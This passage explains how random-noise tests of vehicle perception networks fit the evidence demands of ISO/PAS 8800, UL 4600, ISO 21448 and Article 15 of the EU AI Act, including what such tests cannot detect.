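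ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. According to Abrecht and colleagues, it draws on the idea of listing the sources of a neural network's weaknesses. One of these is brittleness, or sensitivity to small changes in the input. Noise tests provide direct evidence about one form of brittleness, but designed disturbances and unfamiliar objects need their own tests.

UL 4600, which covers autonomous products including driverless cars, calls for developers to provide a safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence. Noise test results could be part of that evidence, alongside labelled tests and driving trials. The safety case should state what the noise test cannot detect, so a reader doesn't mistake a low flip rate for a low miss rate.

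Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers resistance to errors and faults separately from protection against manipulated inputs, so a random-noise test is relevant mainly to resistance to errors and faults. The article does not apply directly to road vehicles, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, but regulators must take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

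Abrecht and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release, because the estimated risk may have been wrong and conditions change. Repeating the noise test on new footage could reveal that an ageing camera has left more detections close to the threshold. It might not reveal a new kind of vehicle, because a detector that confidently labels every scooter rider "pedestrian" gives the same answer with and without noise.
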